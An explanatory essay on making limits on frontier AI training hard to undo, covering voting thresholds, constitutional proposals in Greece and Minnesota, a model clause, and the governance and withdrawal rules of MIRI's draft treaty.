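# Locking in limits on advanced AI development: constitutions, treaties and other commitment devices, and how long they last

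## What it means to lock in a limit on AI

Some proposals would restrict who may train or deploy frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Others would forbid artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Some of these proposals also try to lock in the limit, which means making it hard for a later government, company board or majority of voters to undo.

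No treaty or national constitution in force in October 2026 caps the training of AI systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a proposed statute, the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a model text that states could adopt, and the White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it leaves developers of the largest models free to train them and requires measures such as testing and incident reporting.

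### Measuring the size of a training run

A law that treats large training runs differently from small ones needs a way to measure their size. The usual measure is the total number of FLOP, or arithmetic operations on a computer, used to train a model. The AI Act, for instance, sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Another way is to work from the number of chips in the data centre, their speed and how long they run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and do useful work 40 per cent of the time, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

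Drafters like to define limits in terms of training compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an inspector can check the figure against the chips. Nobody has to agree in advance on what the finished model will be able to do. The drawback is that a model's abilities don't depend on compute alone. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development even if it were below the amounts now in common use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. Such a cap is also easy to loosen, since the parties only have to raise the number. Raising it far enough would in effect end the agreement, so whoever may change the number holds a power close to repeal.

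### Three thresholds

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change or remove than ordinary rules of the same body. It is a matter of degree. Gilbert (2017) explains in *Entrenchment, Incrementalism, and Constitutional Collapse* that where a bare majority can amend most laws, a law that takes two-thirds to amend counts as entrenched by comparison. Any required share above one half, such as two-thirds, is a supermajority.

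The device is also common outside constitutions. Gilbert finds it in company charters, in homeowners' associations and in the compact for Washington's metro system, which the signatories can change only by unanimous consent. Each signatory is therefore a veto player, a person or body who must agree before a change can happen. A second legislative chamber and a president whose signature a bill needs are also veto players.

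A call for "a two-thirds rule" on AI can mean any of three thresholds. The adoption threshold is the share of votes needed to bring a limit into force. The repeal threshold is the share needed to weaken or remove it later. The authorisation threshold is the share needed to permit a particular training run or deployment while the limit stands.

Suppose there is a clause, "no training run above a stated size without approval", and an assembly of 100 members who all vote. A simple majority is 51 votes, and a two-thirds majority is 67.

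| Where the two-thirds rule applies | Votes to adopt | Votes to repeal | Votes to permit a run | Fewest votes that can free a large run once the clause is in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Adoption only | 67 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Repeal only | 51 | 67 | 51 | 51 |
| Authorisation only | 51 | 51 | 67 | 51 |
| Repeal and authorisation | 51 | 67 | 67 | 67 |

If a simple majority is enough to pass the clause, approve a training run or repeal the clause, the clause creates little more than a procedure. The developer has to ask for permission and the members have to vote, but any majority that wants a run can approve it. If the clause passed by 51 votes to 49, it can be repealed if two supporters switch sides.

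If a 100-member legislature needs a two-thirds vote to adopt a limit on AI, 34 members can block it even if 60 want it. If the limit passes with 67 votes and a simple majority can repeal it, 18 supporters must change sides before repeal can succeed. This protection depends on the size of the original coalition, and a single election can remove it if enough supporters lose their seats.

If the two-thirds rule applies to repeal instead, 51 members can adopt the clause and 34 can then block its repeal. But 51 members who lack the votes to repeal the clause can still approve every run that comes before them, which would leave the clause in place without stopping any of those runs.

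If the rule applies only to authorisation, 34 members can block any run, but the other side can repeal the clause with 51 votes, and the run then needs no approval.

The last column of the table gives the fewest votes that can allow a run. This is min(*A*, *R*), where *A* is the authorisation threshold and *R* the repeal threshold, and it doesn't depend on the adoption threshold. In practice, winning votes for repeal can be somewhat harder, because repeal frees every developer at once and a member who would approve one run may not want to free them all. Still, a high authorisation threshold protects little if a bare majority can delete the clause, raise the stated size or lower the threshold.

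Legal scholars disagree about which gap between voting thresholds counts as entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish a rule that is harder to change than it would be under majority rule from a rule that is harder to undo than it was to create. The US Constitution clearly meets the first definition but may not meet the second, because adopting it also required supermajorities. A clause that takes 51 votes to adopt and 67 to repeal meets both. American law has long barred legislatures from protecting ordinary statutes in this way, though Levinson and Sachs note that the limits of the bar are unclear.

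There is a case for making the thresholds for passing and repealing a limit the same. *Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis, 2003) argues that an entrenched measure should generally need a supermajority to pass as well, because the harder vote improves the measure and so makes up for the added danger of being stuck with it. For AI, the drawback is that the coalition of 60 would get nothing.

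Entrenchment also makes the changes that do get through smaller. Gilbert imagines a tax rate of one per cent and three legislators who would prefer two, ten and twenty per cent. They may move to ten under majority rule, but only to about two under unanimity, because the most cautious legislator would block anything larger. Likewise, if raising a cap on training compute required unanimity, the cap could rise only as far as the most reluctant party would accept.

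### Why bind later decision-makers

Restraint is easy while the gains from more advanced AI are distant, but it becomes harder once a rival nears the frontier or the profits from the next model grow. A government that favours a limit today can foresee that it and its successors will find the limit harder to keep. Finke describes one likely trigger, in which a state outside the agreement that was previously far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit.

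A commitment device is an arrangement that makes a promise hard or impossible to break later. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) distinguishes commitment, a deliberate effort to make something hard to change, from entrenchment, the difficulty that results. The effort can fail, and a policy can become entrenched by accident.

Governments sometimes gain from limiting their own future choices. According to Levinson, who draws on the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, the English Crown lost the power to default at will after the Glorious Revolution, and lenders responded with cheaper credit. A policy that a government can easily reverse may fail because people expect the reversal. For example, a government announces that it will build no levees on a flood plain, people build houses there because they expect it to give in, and it does. A cap on AI training could fail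 the same way if investors build data centres expecting that politicians will not leave them idle.

This problem is severe for promises about AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "power shift" problem, in which a penalty that looks large today may look trivial compared with what a state could gain once it has such systems. They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which officials are replaced and their aims change, so evidence of good intentions now reveals little about intentions later. They discuss the use of AI, not its training, but both problems also apply to a government's promise to hold back a training run.

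The classic example of a commitment device is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster built a theory of precommitment on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves when they act now to make a later decision more likely. The act has to set up some process in the outside world, so a private resolution is not enough, and it has to remove an option that would otherwise be available later. Acting now must also meet less resistance than holding out later would. For AI, this last condition favours setting limits early, before many companies depend on the training runs that a limit would forbid.

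Individuals can bind themselves in several ways. *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), lists removing an option, raising its cost, delaying it and avoiding knowledge of it. Whether a whole society can do the same is less clear. The comparison goes back at least to Spinoza, whom Elster quotes as likening Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. In 1979, Elster had suggested that democracies bind themselves through independent central banks and periodic elections.

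Elster later thought he had taken the idea of constitutions as self-binding too seriously. He argued that they may bind people other than their makers, and may lack the power to bind at all. In *Ulises revisitado*, an essay published in Spanish translation, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster finds this too extreme, but closer to the truth than the picture of Ulysses binding himself. His example is the French constitution of 1791, which kept the king from moving troops near the legislature without its consent. The king had no say in that rule. Elster also imagines a 51 per cent majority in a constituent assembly that expects to lose its majority and so requires 67 per cent for repeal. He accepts that real self-binding happens, as when Hungary's constituent assembly of 1989–90 set up a court with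 power to strike down parliament's own laws.

In *Legislatures as Constituent Assemblies*, Elster (2006) raises two further doubts about whether a constitution is a form of self-binding. He argues that a constitution constrains far less than a savings scheme that pays out only at Christmas, and that a convention which dissolves once its work is done no longer exists to be bound.

A limit on AI would mostly bind the "others" in Seip's remark, namely legislators not yet elected and companies that do not yet exist. Its defenders therefore have to show that today's majority is the better judge. In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Pelc (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Ulysses' crew, who hear one order from him before the Sirens' song and another during it, and must decide which to trust. In the myth the answer is easy because the song deprives him of judgement. The choice is harder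 with AI because later legislators will be under more pressure than today's but will also know more about the technology.

### Where a limit can sit

Individuals can have a bank or a court hold them to their promises. A state has no such authority above it, so its promises may prove worthless under strain, according to a view that Levinson traces to Hobbes. The value of a threshold therefore depends on who enforces it, which differs from one level to the next.

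| Level | Who adopts it | Who can undo it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company rule | Board or management; shareholders for some charter rules | Usually the same people | The company itself, under pressure from staff, customers and investors |
| Statute | Legislature, often with a president's signature | Any later legislature, by the same procedure | Regulators and courts |
| Constitution | Constituent assembly, or the amendment procedure | The amendment procedure, usually with a supermajority | Courts, where they can review laws |
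| Treaty | States that ratify it | All parties by consent; one party for itself, where it may withdraw | The other parties, through sanctions or loss of reputation |
| Hardware | Chip makers, or governments that require the mechanism | Whoever holds the keys or can replace the chips | The device, as long as nobody tampers with it |

In the treaty row, undoing a limit is separate from leaving it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, as Finke explains, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides or with every party's consent. If the treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, a state may not withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. In the pessimistic case that Finke assumes, great powers would face few material obstacles to breaking these rules and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

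The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected to Elster that a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend relies on the friend's judgement at midnight, not on a physical restraint. Limits enforced by courts, regulators or treaty partners rely on judgement in the same way. Hardware looks like the nearest thing to a physical restraint, because a chip can be designed to stop without a valid code, but somebody still issues the codes. In one scheme that Finke describes, the signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. Training would therefore require unanimous approval.

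A limit can also last without any special threshold. The US Social Security programme has no legal protection against repeal, yet it is notoriously hard to cut. Levinson and Sachs argue that this is largely because the programme created a large group of recipients who defend it, as President Roosevelt intended. It would be harder to build such a group around a limit on AI, because the people it protects would receive no monthly payment. The companies it restrains would also have a reason to oppose it, since they would know exactly what it costs them.

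## The case for writing the limit into a constitution

A legislature can cap AI training by statute one year and lift the cap by an ordinary majority the next. A constitution ranks above statutes, so an ordinary majority could not lift a cap written into it, and in many democracies the courts could strike down a law meant to get around the cap.

Greek politicians have made this case for AI. Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the government's work on revising the constitution, told state radio that the changes would serve as a long-term guardrail, according to The Star's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*. Konstantinos Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, argues more fully in To Vima that constitutions exist to structure power, constrain authority and protect citizens. Greece's 1975 constitution limited state power after a dictatorship, and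 he thinks the same principles should now constrain power that officials and companies exercise through automated systems.

A constitution also binds the executive, which may want a powerful system more than anyone else in government does. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) discusses a dispute in which the US Department of Defense wanted unrestricted access to the AI company Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic resisted, and the government named it a supply chain risk, a label traditionally reserved for foreign adversaries. The constraints on military use came from a contract, and officials who dislike a contract term can press the supplier to drop it, or they can find another supplier. A use forbidden by the constitution would not be a lawful purpose, whichever company supplied the model.

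Perhaps the best reason to write the limit into a constitution is that it can settle who decides what AI development to allow. Constitutions already do this for declaring war, ratifying treaties and spending public money. A clause on AI could name the body that must approve a training run, the votes required and the reasons it must publish, and leave the technical details to ordinary law. Such a clause would go out of date much later than a list of forbidden systems.

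### Greece's proposed clause

The Greek clause is one part of a revision covering 33 articles (Papadopoulos, *Greek prime minister pushes for constitutional reform*, 2026). Under the proposed Article 5B, AI would have to serve "the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", in the translation The Star printed. The article also calls for limiting the technology's risks and making full use of its advantages.

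This wording doesn't specify which systems it covers, what it forbids or which body is responsible. A lawyer could cite the part about risks to oppose a large training run, or the part about advantages to defend it. Komaitis warned in To Vima that a vague reference to AI would be a symbolic gesture. He wants enforceable duties, such as a right to challenge automated decisions, independent audits and a human who remains legally responsible. These mostly concern how governments use AI on their citizens, so even his stronger version would not stop a company from training a larger model.

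Greece needs two parliaments to revise its constitution. The first decides which articles to revise, an election follows, and the second settles the wording. According to The Press Project, a Greek news site, an article that wins at least 180 of the 300 votes in the first parliament needs only 151 in the second, while one that wins between 151 and 179 needs 180.

The current parliament has held both of its votes on the clause. In July 2026, 161 members voted for it, 94 voted against and 39 answered "present", which amounts to declining to take a position. On 16 September the figures were 161, 95 and 37, according to Skai.gr's report on the revision, *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026). The clause now goes to the parliament that Greeks are due to elect in 2027, where it will need 180 votes.

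Pasok, the main opposition party, answered "present" on 15 provisions that it views favourably, including this one, so the shortfall had little to do with AI. Proto Thema's *Συνταγματική αναθεώρηση* explains that the party feared that if the government got 180 votes now, the next majority could write the final text alone. Newsit's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports that Stylianidis denied the government wanted a blank cheque. If the 37 members who answered "present" in September had voted yes, the clause would have had 198 votes. The election may change those numbers, and the next parliament may change the clause's wording.

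To delete the clause, a later government would have to follow the same procedure, which includes an election and requires 180 votes in parliament either before or after it. Greece may end up with a clause that is hard to remove but doesn't prohibit anything specific.

### Minnesota's amendment on free speech

Minnesota's proposal is more specific but deals with a different subject. *SF 4114* (2026), a state senate bill, would ask voters to amend the free-speech guarantee in the state constitution so that the right "does not apply to artificial intelligence".

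*Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the argument over the state's proposed amendment. Erin Maye Quade, a sponsor, pointed to a lawsuit that followed a Florida teenager's suicide. The chatbot company Character.AI claimed that the US Constitution's free-speech guarantee, the First Amendment, protected what its chatbot had written. A federal court rejected the claim, and the case later settled. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression replied that AI is a tool people use to write and research, so the Minnesota amendment could restrict their speech as well. Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that state constitutions traditionally add to people's liberties, while this amendment would take one away.

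The senate referred SF 4114 to committee in March. The bill called for a public vote in November 2026, but the Minnesota Secretary of State's *Constitutional amendments* page lists only one amendment on that ballot, about school funding, so voters will not decide on the bill this year.

The bill matters to training limits because a developer could challenge them on free speech grounds. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) examines US rules that would require a developer to get approval before training a model, releasing its parameters or letting outside programmers use it. It argues that even if the First Amendment protects language models, an approval procedure contains enough safeguards for developers who feel wronged. An amendment could remove the remaining doubt, but it would have to be to the US Constitution, which outranks Minnesota's.

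Greece has a similar difficulty because the EU's Court of Justice holds that EU law takes precedence over national law, including constitutions. If a Greek ban on large training runs conflicted with the AI Act, a developer could challenge it on that ground.

### Rules on who may give permission

Neither the Greek clause nor the Minnesota amendment settles who may authorise the training of an AI system. As of October 2026, no other constitutional proposal from a government or legislature appears to do so.

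Some proposals come close to a constitutional limit on AI development. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) would have the public help draft principles to guide the training of every model used in a country, whether a company or the state runs it. Those principles would shape how a model behaves, but nobody would need permission to train one. *The KI Constitutional AI Governance Series* (2026), self-published by Kavanagh, the founder of a Michigan company, offers two draft amendments on who governs AI and who owns data.

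The plans to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain are ordinary bills, as Perrigo reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), though the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

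Permission rules are common in other fields. The US aviation regulator approves an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* uses this as one model for AI. Such rules are usually in statutes and regulations, but a few countries have put one in their constitution. Palau's original constitution, for example, allowed nuclear weapons into the country only if three-quarters of the votes in a referendum favoured it.

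Ecuador did the same for genetically modified (GM) crops in the constitution that two-thirds of its voters approved in September 2008. SciDev.Net's report *Ecuador* (2008) quotes Article 401 in English, which declares the country "free of GM seeds and crops" and allows an exception only if it is in the national interest, the president justifies it and the legislature approves it. The quoted text requires no supermajority, so a president with a friendly legislature should have little trouble meeting its terms.

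The ban soon came under pressure from the presidency. Bravo's *Ecuador* (2012), an article on a site that campaigns against GM crops, recounts that President Rafael Correa said in a 2012 interview that he regretted the constitutional ban. In May 2017, as outgoing president, he used a partial veto of a seed bill to propose admitting GM crops for research, according to Ecuador Times' *Transgenics will enter Ecuador through a presidential veto* (2017). The law changed accordingly in June, relying on the exception in Article 401. Critics said nobody had shown the national interest that the article requires, as Inf'OGM, a French site that covers GM organisms, reports. The general ban outlasted the dispute. In July 2025 IICA's *Constitutional legal framework on transgenics* (2025) still described the constitution as prohibiting GM seeds, citing Article 15.

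Ecuador's experience suggests that a constitutional ban can survive a president who dislikes it, and that opponents then turn to the exception. An exception for research would be far more dangerous in a clause on AI. Researchers can plant GM seeds on a test plot without opening the country's farms to them, but AI research often consists of training the model, which is what the limit is meant to prevent.

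### A model clause for AI

A clause for AI could borrow the structure of Article 401 and close some of its gaps:

> 1. Nobody may train or deploy an artificial intelligence system above the limit that the legislature sets by law.
> 2. A law that raises the limit, or changes how officials measure it, needs the votes of two-thirds of all members. A law that lowers the limit needs a simple majority.
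> 3. In the national interest, the legislature may permit one named training run or deployment above the limit by a vote of two-thirds of all members, after the head of government has published the reasons.
> 4. Any resident may ask the constitutional court to enforce this article, and the court may halt a training run while it hears the case.
> 5. No emergency suspends this article.
> 6. An amendment to this article, or to the rules for amending the constitution, needs the votes of two-thirds of all members in each of two successive legislatures, with an election between them.

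Permitting a run, raising the limit and repealing the clause would each require at least a two-thirds vote, so opponents could not avoid one threshold by using a lower one. Each permission would cover only one run, which would rule out a general exemption for research. The clause would still have weak points.

**Defining the covered system.** The clause leaves the limit to the legislature because any figure in the constitution would become outdated. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses FLOP thresholds and acknowledges that new development methods could weaken the treaty. Under paragraph 2, a simple majority could lower the limit in response to better algorithms. But if the legislature never set a limit, paragraph 1 would forbid nothing, and a hostile majority could set the first one absurdly high.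 The clause would need a starting limit that applied until two-thirds voted to raise it.

Defining the limit by ability instead of compute has its own problems. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. The lawmakers' definition quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* instead requires a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. A system that equals people in many fields and surpasses them in few would meet the first definition but might not meet the second. Sponsors can correct a bill quickly, but an error in a constitution would remain until an amendment to fix it succeeded.

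Even the name of the technology may change. Common Dreams also reports that President Trump has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. If a constitution banned "superintelligence" without defining it, lawyers could argue over whether the word meant a system beyond human ability or any AI.

**Standing** is the right to bring a case. US federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, which is hard to do when the feared catastrophe threatens everyone. If nobody can sue over a ban, it depends on the government enforcing it against itself. Ecuador lets any citizen bring a constitutional claim, and paragraph 4 follows that model. Another option is to give standing to a quarter of the members of parliament, as Germany does for the review of laws. This would keep out frivolous cases but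 leave the public dependent on politicians.

Timing matters as much as standing, because a large training run can finish in a few months while a constitutional case may take years. Once the model exists, its developer can copy it, and a judgment against the run will not undo it. The court therefore needs the power to halt a run early, and somebody has to tell the court about it. Paragraph 3 helps with lawful runs because it requires the government to publish its reasons. Only inspectors or whistleblowers would reveal a secret run, and the legislature would have to provide for them separately.

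**Emergency powers.** Many constitutions let the government suspend some rules in a war or disaster. A president who learned that a rival was close to a breakthrough could declare an emergency and order a training run the same day. Paragraph 5 forbids this, and the word "nobody" in paragraph 1 includes the armed forces.

The drawback is that a government might need a powerful system in a real emergency, for instance to find flaws in its own networks during a cyberattack. It would then need the votes of two-thirds of the legislature under paragraph 3, which it could get within days if the parties agree. It is harder to predict whether a court would rule against the government during a war, since judges often defer to the executive on national security. A court may also hesitate to define "national interest" for a president.

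A high repeal threshold fails if a smaller majority can lower it. Suppose the constitution required two-thirds to repeal the AI clause but let a simple majority amend the article containing that requirement. Opponents with 51 of 100 votes could lower the threshold and then repeal the clause. Paragraph 6 prevents this because it covers both the clause and the article that sets the threshold.

Rappaport and McGinnis would object if a narrow majority could adopt such a clause. Supporters could meet that objection by using the paragraph 6 procedure from the start, but the clause might then never be adopted.

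### Clauses that nobody may amend

Some constitutions place certain principles beyond amendment by any majority. The best-known example is Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, the constitution of 1949. Two-thirds of each chamber of parliament can change most of the Basic Law, but Article 79(3) protects human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the federal system from amendment. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates it. The drafters knew that requiring a supermajority was not enough protection, because in 1933 more than two-thirds of the members voting in the German parliament had agreed to give Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself.

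Unamendable clauses can still lose their force. Under Article 146, Germany's Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Courts can also set such clauses aside. Honduras had an unamendable ban on presidential re-election, but its Supreme Court overrode it in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term two years later.

For AI, an unamendable clause would suit a broad principle better than a number. A rule that humans must keep the power to shut down any AI system could plausibly hold for a century, but a FLOP limit could not. Germany left even its debt brake, a constitutional cap on borrowing, open to ordinary amendment. Banning repeal would also make the exception matter more. If nobody can repeal the clause, the votes needed to free a training run are the votes needed to authorise one under the exception, so an unamendable clause with a bare-majority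 exception would protect very little. Opponents of limits could also use an unamendable clause to entrench a version of the right-to-compute laws, which protect computing from regulation.

### A constitution binds one country

One objection is that a constitution applies in only one country. If Greece banned large training runs, a company could rent a data centre elsewhere. A clause could also cover what citizens and domestic companies do abroad, and bar the deployment of foreign models at home. The country could enforce these rules against a company with assets or customers there, but not against a rival government's programme.

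Supporters can reply that a clause in a national constitution would make an international promise more believable. A clause that the next government could not easily repeal would ease the problem of turnover among officials that Patell and Guest describe. Other states would have some reason to expect the policy to continue, if they trusted the courts to enforce it and could check that no secret training runs were taking place.

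The reply is much weaker for the countries that matter most. The MIRI draft centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and President Trump has said his government will "only encourage superintelligence". In China, courts cannot strike down national laws for breaching the constitution. When the leadership wanted to remove the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, the National People's Congress approved the change by 2,958 votes to 2. An American government would have little reason to rely on a Chinese constitutional clause, and would want inspections and a treaty with serious consequences for breaking the promise.

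## The case for a treaty that is hard to amend and costly to leave

A treaty can bind the United States and China at the same time, which neither country's constitution can do. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (MIRI, November 2025), Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but others remained free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the time a rival needs to reach the existing frontier, and building superintelligence could take much longer.

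Each state also has to expect the other to stay, but a penalty for leaving reduces how confident it has to be. Suppose a government gives 3 points to the outcome where both states stay in the treaty, 2 if it leaves while the other stays, 1 if both leave, and 0 if it stays while the other leaves. If *p* is the chance that the other state leaves, staying is worth 3(1 − *p*) on average and leaving is worth 2(1 − *p*) + *p*. Staying is the better choice as long as *p* is below one half. With a half-point penalty for leaving, staying remains better until *p* reaches three-quarters.

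A government may instead think that racing alone is the best outcome. If it scores that outcome 4, leaving beats staying by one point whatever the other side does, and only a penalty of more than one point will keep it in the treaty. Nobody knows the real scores, and because of the power shift problem, a penalty that was large enough at signing might be too small ten years later.

### Training limits in the MIRI draft

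| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | The developer needs no permission |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Parties must prevent the run, unless the agreement's technical body grants an exemption |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Parties must prevent the run |

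The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold. It was already slightly below the frontier in 2025, since training DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the ceiling low to allow for better algorithms, which produce more capable models with the same compute.

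People could keep using existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers have published the parameters of many, so no government could recall those. Substantially changing such a model still takes a lot of computing, so the draft sets a separate limit on further training.

To enforce these limits, inspectors must know where the chips are. Each party would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed they would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years, so cheating with a hidden cluster below the size limit would be slow. Ten thousand similar chips, working at 40 per cent of capacity, would pass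 10²⁴ in about three days.

The draft also restricts research into ways to train powerful models with less computing. It cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, people could eventually train a dangerous model on consumer computers, and inspecting data centres would no longer help.

### Who runs the agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The draft leaves the admission of other members to negotiation, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026, the Council may never grow. The Council would appoint the director-general of a Coalition Technical Body, which would track chips, coordinate inspections and keep a list of permitted training methods.

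Other countries would join without a seat on the Council. They could recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore, but any amendment that the United States and China agreed on would bind every party. By default, under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads power more widely. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its 15-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the other parties elect for two-year terms. If the members cannot agree within 24 hours on a change to the training limits, a majority of those voting decides.

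If all 15 members voted, eight could raise the ceiling even if the United States and China both objected. Exempting a single type of training run would take a two-thirds majority, or ten votes. Supporters of a large run who had only eight votes could therefore raise the ceiling for everyone instead, provided that the director-general proposed it. The later draft removes this loophole and prevents either of the two leading AI powers from being outvoted, but it also gives each of them a veto over almost everything.

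None of the later draft's 15 articles, as MIRI summarises them, states how many countries must ratify the treaty before it enters into force, even though several of its deadlines run from that date. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty enters into force once every state that negotiated it has consented to be bound, unless the states agree otherwise. Both the United States and China would have to ratify if they negotiated alone, which suits the draft's purpose, but if 40 countries negotiated, any one of them could delay the treaty by not ratifying it.

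At the other extreme, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a draft treaty whose cap would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. Any two countries, such as Iceland and Malta, could have brought the cap into force while the United States and China went on training larger models.

### Two ways to change the rules

Under the MIRI draft, the technical body may change definitions and methods, including the training thresholds, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor and the boundaries of forbidden research. These changes stand unless a Council member vetoes them. Amendments, which alter an article's purpose or how the agreement is governed, need the consensus of the whole Council.

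If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general may change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

| Decision | What it requires | What one of the two Council members can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors | Block the run |
| Exempt a run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Permission from the technical body, with no veto | Block the exemption |
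| Raise or lower a training threshold | A change by the technical body, with no veto | Block the change |
| Keep an emergency change after 30 days | Council approval | End the change |
| Amend an article | Council consensus | Block the amendment |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Council consensus | Block the inspection, even on its own territory |

With only two members, a veto and a consensus rule give each state nearly the same power, but the rules differ when one state stalls. If China never replies to a proposal, a technical change goes ahead but an amendment fails.

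Consensus protects the limit well against a change of government in one country. A new American president who wanted larger training runs could not raise the ceiling without Chinese consent. But consensus offers no protection if both governments change their minds. They could quickly raise the ceiling to 10²⁷ FLOP, and the other parties would have no vote. The draft relies on rivalry between the two countries to keep the limit in place, although it also needs them to cooperate daily on inspections.

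The same veto can block a tighter limit. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued, a run at the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after two years, achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep the ceiling as strict as it was at the start, the technical body would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and either country could refuse. A government that wanted more capable models could veto each reduction and wait. The ban on research should slow these gains, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress despite it.

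It would help if either member could lower the ceiling alone but raising it took both. One state might use this power to shut down research on which the other depends more heavily, so the drafters could cap each year's cut at two-thirds, just enough to offset a threefold gain in efficiency. The emergency procedure needs a similar correction, because its wording does not restrict the director-general to tightening the limits. Someone could invoke it to allow a larger model, arguing that the coalition urgently needed one to defend itself against a secret project elsewhere.

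Requiring consensus weakens inspections most, because either country could stop inspectors from visiting a suspected site on its own soil. The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it, and neither the country that asked for it nor the country under suspicion may vote. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this by having the United States and China run their own intelligence operations, protecting whistleblowers and forbidding parties to interfere with one another's satellites. A refusal would also raise suspicion, but suspicion is a poor basis for sanctions, and the accused country could probably block a formal finding against itself too, since the draft's Council decides by consensus.

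### The price of leaving

Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration, although Scher and colleagues intend the halt to end once ASI can be built safely. A state may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement have put its supreme interests at risk. Each state judges this for itself, so the condition would stop few governments.

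During those 12 months, the leaving state must help the others ensure that it won't be able to build dangerous AI. It must transfer its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to a place or body the Council approves, or permanently disable them. A covered cluster is anything more powerful than 16 H100s, which would include nearly every AI data centre. The draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples, so a country might also lose the machines it uses for weather forecasting.

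Even after a former member had given up its chips, the remaining parties could still act against it under Article XII if credible evidence showed that it was working towards ASI. The article gives priority to sanctions and other peaceful measures, but as a last resort it permits sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities.

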